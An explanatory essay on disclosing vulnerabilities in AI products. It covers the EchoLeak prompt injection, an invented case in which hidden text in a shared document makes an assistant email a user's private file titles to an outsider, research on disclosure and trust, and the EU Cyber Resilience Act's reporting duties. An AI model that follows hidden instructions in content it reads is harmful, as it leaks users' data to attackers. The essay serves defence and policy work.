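Microsoft's one-sentence description of EchoLeak, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, called it an "AI command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. EchoLeak's severity score was 9.3 out of 10. The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, shows only a dash for the affected version. Customers had nothing to install, so they didn't need a version number. But neither the description nor the dash would help a company work out when it had been exposed or whether to look for signs of a leak.

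An advisory for a hosted AI product should therefore give the dates of exposure in place of a version number. It should also specify what kind of repair the vendor made and what risk remains. Here is how Larkspur might announce the leak in Wren:

> *Summary.* Hidden text in a shared document could make Wren email the titles of a user's private files to an outsider. *Exposure.* The problem affected Wren in the Larkspur web app from 7 September to 13 November 2026. Wren was using Tern 2.1. *Severity.* The CVSS 3.1 score is 3.5 (low). An attacker needed a Larkspur account, and the user had to ask for a summary. *Repair.* Since 13 November, Wren has had to ask before it sends any email. On 2 December Larkspur added a filter for hidden text. *Testing.* Wren sent the titles in 14 of 40 attempts before the repair and in none of 2,900 afterwards. *Remaining risk.* Hidden text may still affect a summary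 or make Wren draft an email, so users should read each draft before approving it. *Exploitation.* Larkspur checked every email that Wren sent during the exposure period and found no leaks except in the finder's tests. *Action.* Administrators can review those emails on the activity page. *Dates.* The finder reported the problem on 11 November 2026 and agreed to publication on 12 February 2027.

Telling users about the remaining risk matters because a user who thinks that Larkspur has removed the weakness is more likely to approve a draft without reading it. Vendors may be tempted to leave this risk out because it sounds like an admission that the repair failed. Stating how many times someone tried to reproduce the weakness matters for a similar reason, since "no longer reproducible" could mean that someone tried only twice. Vendors that sell in the EU may also have a legal duty to tell users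 about a vulnerability.

Larkspur has already protected its own users, but its advisory leaves out the hidden text because other products use Tern 2.1 and their makers may not have tested them yet. Vendors should also leave out wordings that get past a filter, people's private data and any dangerous answers that a jailbreak produced. They can still help other developers test for the weakness. For example, Larkspur could publish a harmless document whose hidden text makes an assistant add a made-up word to its summary. Developers could test their products with it without learning how to steal anything.

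Some people need more detail than the public gets. Under OpenAI's plan, each organisation receives the detail its job requires. This may be only the traces an attack leaves in network logs, or it may include a working exploit. Larkspur could likewise give the full text to Tern's maker and to developers who use the model, and set a date for publishing it. Without a date, other researchers may never be able to check whether the repair works.

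## How disclosure affects users' trust

By the time Larkspur publishes its advisory about Wren, the assistant is safer than it was when nobody knew about the flaw, but a customer who reads the advisory may trust it less than before. Vendors who expect that reaction have a reason to fix flaws silently. There is some evidence on whether customers react this way, but most of it concerns mobile phone providers, drug makers and ordinary software companies.

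### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is what users believe about a product or its vendor, and trustworthiness is whether the product or vendor deserves that belief. Researchers don't always separate the two. *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) uses a common definition from management research: trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, whether or not you can monitor them. That willingness depends on beliefs about the other party's competence, integrity and benevolence. Questionnaires that produce a "trustworthiness" score measure those beliefs, so they can't establish whether a chatbot leaks email.

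Disclosure can change users' trust in a product and the product's trustworthiness at different times and in opposite directions. A repair makes the product more trustworthy even if no user hears about it. Publishing the details before a repair exists can make it temporarily less trustworthy. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets when finders had disclosed a vulnerability in full than when they had disclosed it in a more limited way. In the EchoLeak case, Microsoft's customers trusted Copilot too much from at least January to May 2025. Microsoft published its advisory in June, so any loss of trust it caused came after the repair.

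Disclosure helps users when it makes their beliefs about a system more accurate, even if it lowers their trust. Someone who gives confidential contracts to an assistant that leaks data, for example, would be better off trusting it less.

Users learn from an advisory that the product had a weakness and may have others, but also that somebody was looking for weaknesses and the vendor acted on what they found. How this affects their trust depends on what they believed beforehand. Those who assumed the product was safe mostly notice the weakness. Security engineers, who assume that all software has flaws, learn little from one more and a good deal from how the vendor handled it. Advisories are less reassuring for many AI flaws, because the vendor can only say that attacks now succeed less often, not that it has removed the flaw.

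### When openness is a signal

Economists call an action a signal if observers can use it to infer a quality they can't see. This works only if the action is harder for those who lack the quality. In Michael Spence's classic example, employers can infer ability from a degree only if weaker candidates find the degree harder to earn.

An AI vendor's promise to publish every confirmed flaw within 90 days can help customers identify careful vendors if only careful vendors gain by making it. Suppose a reputation for careful security is worth £5 million a year. A careful vendor has few flaws and enough engineers, so keeping the promise costs it £2 million. A careless vendor would have to spend £9 million on repairs and on replacing the customers it lost, so it doesn't make the promise. A web page with a disclosure policy and an email address might cost either vendor £20,000, so both would publish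 one and customers couldn't use it to tell which vendor was careful.

Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all vendors are careful, and that 80% of careful vendors and 20% of careless ones publish detailed advisories. A vendor that publishes them then has an 80% chance of being careful, since 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If careless vendors start to publish equally detailed advisories as often as careful ones, that chance falls to 50%, which is what a customer would have guessed before seeing any advisories.

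Users can learn most from the parts of a disclosure programme that are difficult for a vendor with many flaws: paying for every valid report, explaining the cause and remaining risk of each flaw, and letting finders publish on a fixed date. Announcing a programme is much easier. In *The Rise of Bug Bounty Programs in S-1 Filings*, HackerOne, which sells such programmes, encourages companies to mention their bounty in the document they file before selling shares to the American public, to show that they take security seriously. Adding that sentence takes almost no effort. More than a third of AI vendors have no public reporting channel, so having one distinguishes a vendor from those, but not from a vendor that has a channel and ignores it.

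Some AI companies have faced official inquiries after their own disclosures, so an honest vendor can look worse than a silent one with the same problems. When the law requires every vendor to disclose flaws, customers can't infer much about a vendor from the fact that it did, so they have to look at how well it explained and repaired the flaw.

### Share prices after a disclosure

Researchers have measured investors' reactions more often than users'. They usually do this with an event study, in which they estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the announcement, mostly from the movement of the whole market, and subtract that from the actual movement. If the shares would have risen by 1% that day but rose by 0.4%, the abnormal return is −0.6%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over a few days.

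Telang and Wattal's *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), the best-known study of vulnerabilities, covered 147 announcements and found that the firm's stock price fell by about 0.6% on average, a loss of roughly $860 million per announcement. The loss was greater for severe vulnerabilities and for those without a patch on the day of the announcement. The finding about patches gives some support to coordinated disclosure, since it suggests that investors forgive a flaw more easily when a fix is available at the time of the announcement.

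Ottonello and Rizzo (2024), in *Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?*, looked at vulnerabilities in the products of 66 software companies from 2006 to 2023 and linked each company to the firms that bought its software. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) studied 54 cases in which companies listed in the United States reported a serious cybersecurity incident to investors.

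| Event | Whose shares | Average change | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability announced | The software vendor's | About −0.6% | Telang and Wattal |
| Vulnerability announced | The software vendor's | −0.22% to −0.27% over three days | Ottonello and Rizzo |
| Vulnerability announced | The vendor's customers' | No significant change over three days, then −0.6% to −0.8% in the next quarter | Ottonello and Rizzo |
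| Attack through a vulnerability | The attacked customer's | −1.08% to −1.28% over three days | Ottonello and Rizzo |
| Serious incident reported | The affected company's | −3.07% over seven days | *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* |

A vendor that hides a flaw may avoid a small loss while another company, often its customer, bears a larger one. A disclosed vulnerability costs the vendor about 0.25%, while an incident costs the company that suffers it about 3%. If the vendor bore both losses, hiding a flaw would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of an incident by less than about 8 percentage points (0.25 / 3.07).

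The incident figure is also very uncertain. Returns varied so much between cases (the standard deviation was 9.36%) that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5% to −5.6%. Share prices also become more erratic around cyber incidents, and incidents that happen close together are not independent observations, so ordinary statistical tests can make an effect look more certain than it is. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* adjusted for both problems in data from 2012 to 2022 and found no significant effect across the market.

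Even a reliable 0.25% fall in share price would be weak evidence about users' trust. Investors may be thinking about the cost of repairs or lawsuits, and they may expect customers to stay because changing software is a nuisance. Event studies would be even less informative about many AI products. Microsoft and Google sell so many other things that a flaw in one assistant could destroy its users' trust without visibly moving the share price.

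### Confession and exposure

Experiments come closer to measuring users' beliefs, and they suggest that it matters who first discloses a problem. Fennis and Stroebe gave 65 Dutch students a newspaper article about an invented drug company whose cholesterol medicine caused headaches. In one version, the company announced the problem itself at a press conference, while in the other, an outside agency exposed it. The students could then order a free health check on CD-ROM from the same company. Of those who read about the company's own announcement, 59% (20 of 34) ordered it, compared with 13% (4 of 31) of those who read about the exposure.

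There are two plausible explanations. People expect companies to protect themselves, so one that volunteers bad news seems honest. And when an outsider reveals a problem, people may suspect that the company was hiding it and conclude that it is serious.

Two further experiments, with 71 and 74 students, varied the company's reputation as well. In one, a chemical manufacturer had spilled waste into the Rhine. Students rated its trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 5:

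| Company's earlier reputation | Company announced the spill | Environmental group exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.83 | 2.31 |
| Good | 2.77 | 2.78 |

Announcing the spill helped the company with a poor reputation and made no difference to the one with a good reputation. The third experiment, about an insurer that had wrongly rejected customers' claims, had a similar result. A well-regarded AI company may therefore gain little trust by disclosing its own vulnerabilities, while companies that users already doubt may gain the most.

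All three experiments compared companies that disclosed bad news themselves with companies that were exposed by others. None included students who had heard no bad news, so the results don't show whether a company that discloses a problem ends up more trusted than one whose problem never becomes public. A vendor deciding whether to publish a flaw is usually making that comparison. The results suggest that disclosure is sensible if the vendor thinks the finder will publish anyway, but they provide much less reason to disclose a flaw that only its own staff know about.

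Coordinated disclosure also mixes the two conditions, because the vendor and finder usually publish on the same day. A newspaper can then report "Microsoft fixes flaw" or "Researchers break into Copilot" with equal accuracy. The vendor has some influence over which version gets reported, since its advisory can be the fuller account. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, point to evidence that a confession works better when it gives details of what went wrong. This is another argument against one-sentence advisories, although the research concerns transgressions in general, not software.

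Customers may also react less than either side expects. In *Wait, Is This Dangerous For Me?*, Schlackl and Pethig (2024) asked 95 American adults to name their mobile phone provider. One group then read that this provider had suffered a data breach, a second read about a breach at a provider they didn't use, and a third read no news. The first group had a slightly worse general attitude towards their provider than the third (4.71 against 5.57 on a seven-point scale). These two groups didn't differ significantly on the other eight measures, including trust and the intention to switch, and one significant result in nine could easily be chance.

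People who read about a breach at somebody else's provider rated its competence much lower (4.10) than customers of a breached provider rated theirs (5.51). Perhaps good experiences protect a company's reputation among its own customers. But people may have already thought badly of the other providers, and the experiment did not include anyone who rated another provider without reading about a breach. It was a pilot with about 30 people in each group, so it can't rule out a moderate effect. The studies of real breaches that Schlackl and Pethig review find that affected customers spend less, but generally only for a few months.

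### Users of AI products

No published experiment appears to have measured how reading a vulnerability advisory changes AI users' trust. The closest studies are about related experiences, such as probing a chatbot or learning that it is manipulative.

The first difficulty for advisories is that people are already very confident in AI and in themselves. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 97% of users trusted AI agents to carry out tasks correctly, and about 75% felt sure they could notice problems. Users who had had a bad experience with AI were just as overconfident. If a failure they experienced themselves did not make them more cautious, an advisory about someone else's may not either.

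People also test chatbots for themselves, and draw the wrong conclusions. Jan Tolsdorf and colleagues studied 254 people who held 551 open-ended chatbot conversations, as described in the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*. Many participants asked trick questions, and trusted the chatbot more when the tricks didn't work. Their trust rose whether or not they had noticed a problem. Tolsdorf says ordinary users lack effective ways to test a model. They might check that it refuses to explain how to build a bomb but overlook a subtler bias. The study also suggests that people who have had a smooth, helpful conversation will believe their own impression over a third party's warning, which is the clearest sign that disclosure might change users' trust very little, even when it should.

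*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) suggests the opposite when a warning is hard to miss. Participants dealt with a manipulative AI agent, some through an interface that exposed its tactics. Those who saw the tactics rated their trust in the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 for the others, a large difference by the usual standards of such experiments. Everyone learned the agent's true incentive at the end, but the group that had seen the tactics still rated its advice lower.

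Timing may explain much of the contrast. The interface worked while people were using the agent, whereas an advisory usually comes out months after the conversations it concerns. The problems also differ, because manipulation reflects on the agent's motives and most vulnerabilities reflect on the vendor's competence. Finally, nobody had repaired the manipulative agent, so participants learned of a problem but not of a fix.

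By the end of the study, both groups also had less trust in AI in general. It is unclear how much of this came from dealing with the agent and how much from learning the truth about it. If disclosures have the same effect, a vendor that reports a flaw will reduce trust in its competitors too. Openness would then be a less useful signal, because users would not distinguish the vendor that reported a flaw from those that kept quiet.

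A larger body of research examines whether people trust a text or its author less when they learn that AI helped to write it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises this work, including 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which admitting the use of AI consistently reduced trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles, and trust declined only when a detailed notice explained how the newsroom had used AI. These labels disclose the use of a tool rather than a fault that needs repair, so headlines such as "disclosure lowers trust in AI" are not evidence about vulnerability advisories. In that study, readers who saw a notice also checked sources more often, even when the notice was a single line and their trust did not fall. It would be worth testing whether advisories could likewise make users more careful without changing how much trust they report.

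### The claim about structured flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues argue that their process for reporting AI flaws "could significantly enhance public trust in AI systems". They support this with reasoning and the history of security disclosure, but ran no experiments with human subjects. They describe themselves as proponents of coordinated disclosure. Their trial at DEF CON tested whether people could use the process and did not measure public trust.

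They argue that fair decisions on reports prevent two kinds of damage to public trust. If a vendor accepts an unsound report, such as one based on a biased sample, the public loses trust in a system that works. If someone rejects a sound report, the public loses trust in both the vendor and whoever rejected it. An independent panel should make fewer such mistakes than a vendor judging itself.

The panel would have to be very accurate, though. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 rejected reports reach it on appeal, 20 of them are sound, and it decides nine out of ten correctly. It would accept 18 of the sound reports and 8 of the 80 unsound ones, so nearly a third of the reports it accepted would be unsound. The same problem arises whenever most appeals are weak.

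The process would also publish more bad news, since it covers biased and unreliable behaviour as well as security. The experiments on confession suggest this might help a distrusted vendor if the flaws would have come out anyway. For a popular vendor, trust could stay the same or fall. A weaker claim is more plausible, which is that structured disclosure gives people better reasons for whatever trust they have. Researchers could test this by showing different groups of users the same flaw as an advisory, a finder's blog post or a panel's decision, and another group nothing. They would need to include vendors with good and bad security records, and check whether users trusted those with good records more.

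### Who reads advisories

Consumers rarely read advisories. They hear about a flaw from the news or a colleague, if at all, and usually cannot judge whether a fix is adequate. Advisories therefore influence consumers mainly through journalists and others who interpret the advisories for them.

Business buyers have more reason to read advisories and more ways to respond. They can question a vendor before signing a contract, restrict what an assistant may open, or choose a competitor. Ottonello and Rizzo found that companies were more likely to hire a cybersecurity firm after a vulnerability appeared in software they used. But buyers' attention is also limited, and they may read an advisory and do nothing for months. According to industry figures that Ottonello and Rizzo cite, an average company uses about 110 applications, and only 10% of organisations dealt with all their open vulnerabilities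 within a year of first assessing them.

Security researchers read the advisory, and some have seen the correspondence behind it. They care about whether the vendor answered, told the truth and kept to the agreed date. Their opinion matters beyond their numbers because they decide whether to report the next flaw privately, and because journalists call them for comment. A vendor whose advisory plays down the problem to reassure consumers can lose the trust of researchers who know better.

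### What an outsider can check

A buyer can learn something about how a vendor handles flaws by checking whether it has a working security contact, which is the easiest thing to check. Pen Test Partners' *A security researcher has made contact. What do I do?* advises companies to set up a security address and monitor it. An outsider can find the address in a minute but can't see whether anyone reads the messages. Hunt, in *The responsibility of public disclosure*, describes trying to tell the toolmaker Black & Decker that its customers' data was publicly accessible. After trying two channels over 38 hours, he still hadn't reached anyone who could deal with it. A buyer can test a vendor's contact by sending a genuine question about the policy's scope and seeing whether a person replies. Such checks can be unfair to a small open-source project that has no policy but answers its email within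 the hour.

Response times are more informative when it is clear what they measure. A quick acknowledgement may be automatic. The time to a fix matters more, although a fix can be slow for several reasons. According to The Hacker News (2026), Varonis Threat Labs reported three vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Personal in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. These dates show that users waited about eight months for the patches, but not whether Microsoft had reduced the danger earlier. Averages can also hide the worst cases. A vendor that closes nine reports in ten days each and leaves a tenth open for a year can truthfully advertise an average of ten days for closed reports, so the age of the oldest open report is also useful to know.

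Published advisories show that a vendor discloses some of its flaws and how well it explains them, but their number is a poor guide to the product's security. Suppose one vendor finds 12 of its product's 20 flaws and publishes them all, while another finds six of its product's 60 flaws and publishes three. The product with fewer flaws has four times as many advisories. Counts of CVE IDs have the same problem, and they also miss some repairs. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google patched a weakness in its Gemini assistant for which SafeBreach, the company that found it, lists no CVE ID. Users will usually learn more from reading two or three advisories closely than from counting them.

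Users can easily check whether a vendor credits outside finders by reading its advisories. Regular credit suggests that outsiders report flaws and that the vendor is willing to say so. However, some finders prefer to stay anonymous, and a vendor with a strong internal team may have few outsiders to thank. Naming people also takes little effort, so a vendor can credit finders generously while paying them little and fixing flaws slowly.

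The share of reports that a vendor has fixed depends heavily on which reports it counts, even though it looks like the most direct measure. If two vendors each receive 100 sound reports, one might accept 40 and fix 38, for a rate of 95%. The other might accept 80 and fix 60, for a rate of only 75%, despite fixing 22 more. For AI products, a buyer should also ask what the vendor means by "fixed".

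How a vendor treats critics is the hardest thing to judge. An opinion piece in the trade publication *Corporate Compliance Insights* recommends that companies communicate respectfully with finders and escalate disputes before they turn into revenge. An outsider can look for cases where someone published against the vendor's wishes and see whether the vendor corrected the facts, threatened legal action or closed the person's account. Public complaints give only one side, and critics make mistakes, as VulnCheck did when it misread the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger. Researchers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement can't complain publicly, so a vendor with no visible critics may have treated people well or may have strict contracts. A buyer can get some idea of which by reading the terms that finders must accept.

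## What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of AI products

Most vendors have so far chosen whether to offer a security contact, a disclosure policy and public advisories. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes all three compulsory for many products sold in Europe, wherever the vendor is based. The full text is *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). Since 11 September 2026, vendors have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

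The European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the Act in July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to consult it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Which AI products the Act covers

The Act applies to "products with digital elements". These are hardware or software that a company supplies commercially in the EU and that people can be expected to connect to a device or network. A free product counts if giving it away is part of a business. The Act calls the vendor the "manufacturer", meaning whoever markets the product under their own name.

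A product also includes its "remote data processing". This is processing on distant computers that the product needs for at least one of its functions, done by software that the vendor designed or whose design the vendor is responsible for.

An AI app that people install on their phones is a product with digital elements. If the vendor runs its own model on its own servers, that software is remote data processing, because the app could not answer a question without it. The vendor must handle vulnerabilities on the servers as it does those in the app. But if the app sends questions to a general-purpose model that another company developed and hosts, that company's service is not part of the app. The vendor is still responsible for its own code, including the code that builds the prompts and acts on the answers.

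The Act generally does not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. Under the European Commission's guidance, whether software counts as a product depends on where it runs, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's independent summary, *European Commission guidance on the CRA*. A downloaded app or a browser extension is a product, but being accessible through a browser does not by itself make software a product.

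The Act's coverage is rather arbitrary. If a vendor offers an assistant both as an app and on a website, the Act covers the servers because the app needs them, and website users will probably benefit too. A competitor that offers an equally powerful chatbot without an app has no duties under the Act, although other EU law covers many cloud services. Wren, the invented assistant in Larkspur's web app, would be outside the Act until Larkspur released an installable app that relied on it.

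An open-weight model published free of charge is the hardest case. The Act defines software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code", and a vendor could argue that a file of weights is only a list of numbers. But developers usually publish weights with code to run them, and that code does nothing useful without the weights, so a court might well treat the two as one product.

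If it did, the next issue would be whether the release was commercial. A university that publishes a model and earns nothing from it would be outside the Act. A company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid platform might be covered, because intending to make money from other services can make the supply commercial. Charging more for support than it costs, or requiring users' personal data for most purposes other than improving the software, can also make it commercial.

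The Act is more lenient towards free and open-source software, which it treats as commercial only if the maker earns money from it. To qualify as free and open-source, software must have open source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Some open-weight models have licences that forbid certain uses, so they may not qualify even though anyone can download them.

A company that builds a free model into a product it sells is responsible for the whole product, including the model. Someone who substantially changes another vendor's product, for example by fine-tuning its model for a new purpose, also takes on a manufacturer's duties if they supply the result commercially. A website does not become a supplier just by hosting a download.

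A robot with a built-in model is much easier to classify. The Act covers the hardware, the software inside it and any app that the owner needs to control it. An early draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives the example of a fitness wearable and the phone app that displays its measurements, which form a single product even though the owner downloads the app separately. The robot's maker must handle the model's vulnerabilities even if it bought the model from another company. Medical robots and self-driving cars are mostly outside the Act because they have their own EU rules.

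The Act requires stricter checks before sale for products it lists as "important", including internet-connected toys that talk and general-purpose virtual assistants for the home. Vendors of these products can assess their own compliance only if they follow recognised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it. The listing depends on a product's core function, so a robot vacuum cleaner is not listed just because it contains a voice assistant.

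### Lighter duties for open-source stewards

Many AI products depend on free, open-source libraries. An organisation that gives such a library sustained support may be an "open-source software steward" if the library is meant for commercial use and the organisation keeps the project viable. For example, a foundation that maintains a popular library for loading model files could be a steward.

Stewards must write a security policy that encourages developers to handle vulnerabilities properly and share information about them. They must cooperate with the authorities and, if they help develop the software, report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must also report severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for its development. They don't have to guarantee years of free updates, and authorities cannot fine them. A volunteer who contributes code to someone else's project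 has no duties under the Act.

These lighter rules suit projects such as curl, whose maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle. Companies that use the library, however, have to repair its vulnerabilities in their own products even if the project does not.

### Eight requirements for handling vulnerabilities

Part II of the Act's Annex I sets eight requirements for handling vulnerabilities. They apply to all covered products and do not mention AI models, so an AI vendor has to work out what each one means for a model.

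The vendor must *identify and document vulnerabilities and components*, including by keeping a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of at least the components the product uses directly. An AI vendor should list the exact version of the model as well as the libraries that run it. But a list of direct components could include Tern 2.1, the model behind Wren, and omit the older model that Tern's maker trained it from. If someone later found a backdoor in the older model, Larkspur could not tell from its list that Wren might be affected. Vendors do not have to publish the list, but authorities can ask for it.

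The vendor must remediate vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk, but the Act sets no number of days. It also allows some vulnerabilities to be "mitigated" rather than fixed, so a vendor that cannot remove a prompt injection can probably comply by limiting what the model is allowed to do. Where technically feasible, vendors must provide security updates separately from new features. This is easier for a filter than for a retrained model, because a model retrained to resist an attack may also answer ordinary questions differently.

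The Act also requires *regular and effective tests*, but does not specify how many. Trying an attack once and seeing it fail is hardly an effective test of a model. A vendor that replaces its model every few months should also repeat old attacks on each new version.

Once an update is available, the vendor must publish information about the fixed vulnerability. It has to describe the vulnerability, identify the affected product, explain the impact and severity, and help users protect themselves. This rules out most silent fixes. A vendor may delay publication in justified cases until users have had a chance to install the patch, but that reason rarely applies to a hosted model, which the vendor updates for everyone at once. Because the duty covers only "fixed" vulnerabilities, a vendor might avoid publishing information about a prompt injection vulnerability by claiming that it had only reduced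 the attack's success rate.

The vendor must adopt and enforce a policy on coordinated disclosure. The policy should give the vendor time to diagnose and repair a vulnerability before the details become public. Finders should also be able to report through a national CSIRT, anonymously if they wish. Many AI vendors have no public reporting channel and will have to create one if they sell covered products in the EU. Vendors do not have to pay for reports or offer a safe harbour, and the Act only encourages EU countries to protect researchers from prosecution and civil claims.

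The vendor must provide a contact address to make it easier to share information about potential vulnerabilities, both in its own code and in other companies' components. A separate article requires a single point of contact for users that does not rely only on automated tools. An AI company therefore cannot make its chatbot the only way to report that the chatbot is leaking data.

The vendor needs a way to distribute updates securely, and automatically where appropriate. For a model stored on a phone or robot, the device should check that a new weights file comes from the vendor before loading it. Otherwise an attacker could use the update system to install a poisoned model. Updates to a hosted model never pass through the user's device, so the vendor has to protect its own servers and release process.

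Finally, *security updates must be prompt and free*, with a message telling users what to do. Products made to order for a business that has agreed to other terms are an exception. If only a vendor's premium model resists an attack, the vendor cannot simply tell customers on the basic plan to pay for an upgrade. A vendor may stop repairing an old version of its software if users can move to the latest one without paying for the software or new hardware. If a phone maker's new AI model needs a faster chip, the company would have to keep repairing the old model during its support period.

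### Flaws in components and the support period

A vendor that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. The vendor must also fix its own product and share any code it wrote to fix the component. Sharing the code should help open-source maintainers, who often receive reports without a patch.

The duty is harder to apply to a model. Suppose Larkspur discovers that a phrase makes Tern ignore its instructions. If Tern runs inside Larkspur's app, it is a component and Larkspur must tell Tern's maker. If Larkspur only sends requests to Tern over the internet, the maker could say that Tern is a separate service. Larkspur might also decide that the real vulnerability is in its own product, because the product let Tern send email without asking. It would then have nothing to report about the component, even though other products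 using Tern might have the same problem. The Act does not require Larkspur to warn those products' makers directly.

All these duties last for the support period, which must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product. This period is normally at least five years, but may be shorter for a product with a shorter life. Before a customer buys, the vendor has to state the month and year in which support ends. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later.

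Many AI models go out of use in much less than five years. An app's vendor can replace one hosted model with another and keep supporting the app. A robot's maker has less freedom if the robot's chip can run only one kind of model. The maker's contract with the model's developer should cover repairs for as long as the maker has promised customers support, because the developer may move on to newer models before then.

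Replacing a product's model can also count as a "substantial modification", which would require the vendor to check the product against the Act again, much as if it were new. A security update that only reduces risk does not normally count, but a new model that can read web pages or use new tools may do so if it makes possible attacks the vendor has never assessed.

### What vendors must report since September 2026

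The reporting duty came into force before the rest of the Act and also covers products already on the market. A vendor must report a vulnerability once it becomes aware that attackers are exploiting it. The Act counts a vulnerability as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission.

A private report from a finder therefore does not by itself trigger the duty to report. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, exclude vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing from that duty. If Microsoft was right that nobody had used EchoLeak against its customers, it would not have had to report the vulnerability even under today's rules.

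Vendors must also report severe incidents. An incident is severe if it could weaken the product's protection of sensitive data or important functions, or lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. According to the recitals, these are mainly attacks on the vendor's development or maintenance processes. An intruder who replaced the weights file that a company's robots download as an update would cause a severe incident, even if the robots had no vulnerability.

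| Step | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware, naming the EU countries where the vendor knows the product is available | Within 24 hours, also stating whether the vendor suspects an unlawful or malicious act |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, with the general nature of the vulnerability and attack, and any protective measures | Within 72 hours, with the nature of the incident, a first assessment and any protective measures |
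| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Within one month after the 72-hour notification |

The 14-day deadline for the final report starts when the vendor has a measure that reduces the danger, even if the measure does not eliminate it. This works reasonably well for prompt injection, which may never be completely fixed. If the vendor has no such measure, no final report is due, but the CSIRT can ask for progress reports.

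### Who receives a report and who else learns of it

Vendors file reports on the Single Reporting Platform, a website that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened on the day the reporting duty began. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) describes how it works. A vendor's representative logs in with two or more forms of identification, chooses a national CSIRT and fills in an online form. The first version is only in English and cannot accept reports directly from a vendor's software. Representatives whose link to the vendor is still unverified can file up to 20 reports, which helps companies that learn of the platform only when they have an attack to report.

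The right CSIRT is usually in the EU country where the vendor mainly makes decisions about its products' security. American AI companies often make those decisions in the US, so they would use the EU country where they have the most employees. A vendor with no EU office uses the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, of its importer, then its distributor, then most of its users. Markovic points out that a report to the wrong CSIRT may be invalid, and the vendor would have to submit it again.

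ENISA normally sees the report at the same time as the first CSIRT, which then forwards it to the CSIRTs of the other EU countries where the product is available. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, CSIRTs also give some of the information to the national authorities that enforce the Act. The article that extends the duty to stewards applies only from December 2027, the date Markovic also gives, but the factsheet lists stewards beside vendors without giving them a later starting date.

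In exceptional circumstances, the CSIRT that first receives a report may delay forwarding it for security reasons, such as an ongoing coordinated disclosure or a fix that the vendor expects to release shortly. The delay may last only as long as strictly necessary. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting says that the Commission adopted more detailed conditions in December 2025. These are now Delegated Regulation 2026/881.

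In rarer cases, ENISA may receive only an outline. For this to happen, the vendor must indicate that attackers have used the vulnerability in only one EU country, that sharing the details would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing them would create an immediate and serious security risk. None of these exceptions gives the vendor more time to file its report.

The vendor must also tell affected users, and sometimes all users, about the vulnerability and how to protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours, but if the vendor takes too long, the CSIRT can inform users itself. Once attacks have begun, the vendor therefore cannot use an embargo agreed with a finder to keep customers completely uninformed, although it can still withhold the text of the attack.

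Finders may eventually be able to report through the platform too. Before the launch, ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page said that anyone could use it for voluntary reports from September 2026, but ENISA has postponed that feature to a later version.

### A prompt injection under attack

Suppose Larkspur makes its security decisions in the Netherlands and has released a phone app that includes Wren. In early 2027, a finder reports that hidden text in a shared document can make Wren send the user's files to a stranger. The table shows what happens next.

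| Date in 2027 | Event | Effect under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The finder reports the flaw, and both sides agree to publish on 3 May | Larkspur has nothing to report, because it knows of no attack |
| 1 March | A customer complains that Wren emailed a contract to a stranger | Larkspur should investigate at once |
| 2 March, 10:00 | Larkspur's logs show that an attacker used the flaw | The 24-hour and 72-hour periods begin, and Larkspur must inform users |
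| 2 March, 18:00 | Larkspur stops Wren from sending email and warns the affected customers | The 14-day period begins |
| 3 March, 10:00 | Deadline for the early warning | Larkspur must have notified the Dutch CSIRT and ENISA through the platform |
| 5 March, 10:00 | Deadline for the fuller notification | Larkspur must describe the attack in general terms and explain that it has switched off email |
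| 16 March | Deadline for the final report | Larkspur must give the severity, the impact and details of the repair |

The least certain date in this timeline is 2 March. A complaint alone is probably not reliable evidence of an attack, since Wren might have sent the contract by mistake. But Larkspur already knew about the flaw, and an authority might decide that the complaint should have been enough to alert Larkspur to an attack. A careful vendor would send the early warning on 2 March, because it requires little information.

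Because of its agreement with the finder, Larkspur can ask the Dutch CSIRT to delay forwarding the report. It should also tell the finder about the attack and discuss publishing before May, especially since affected customers will already have received a warning.

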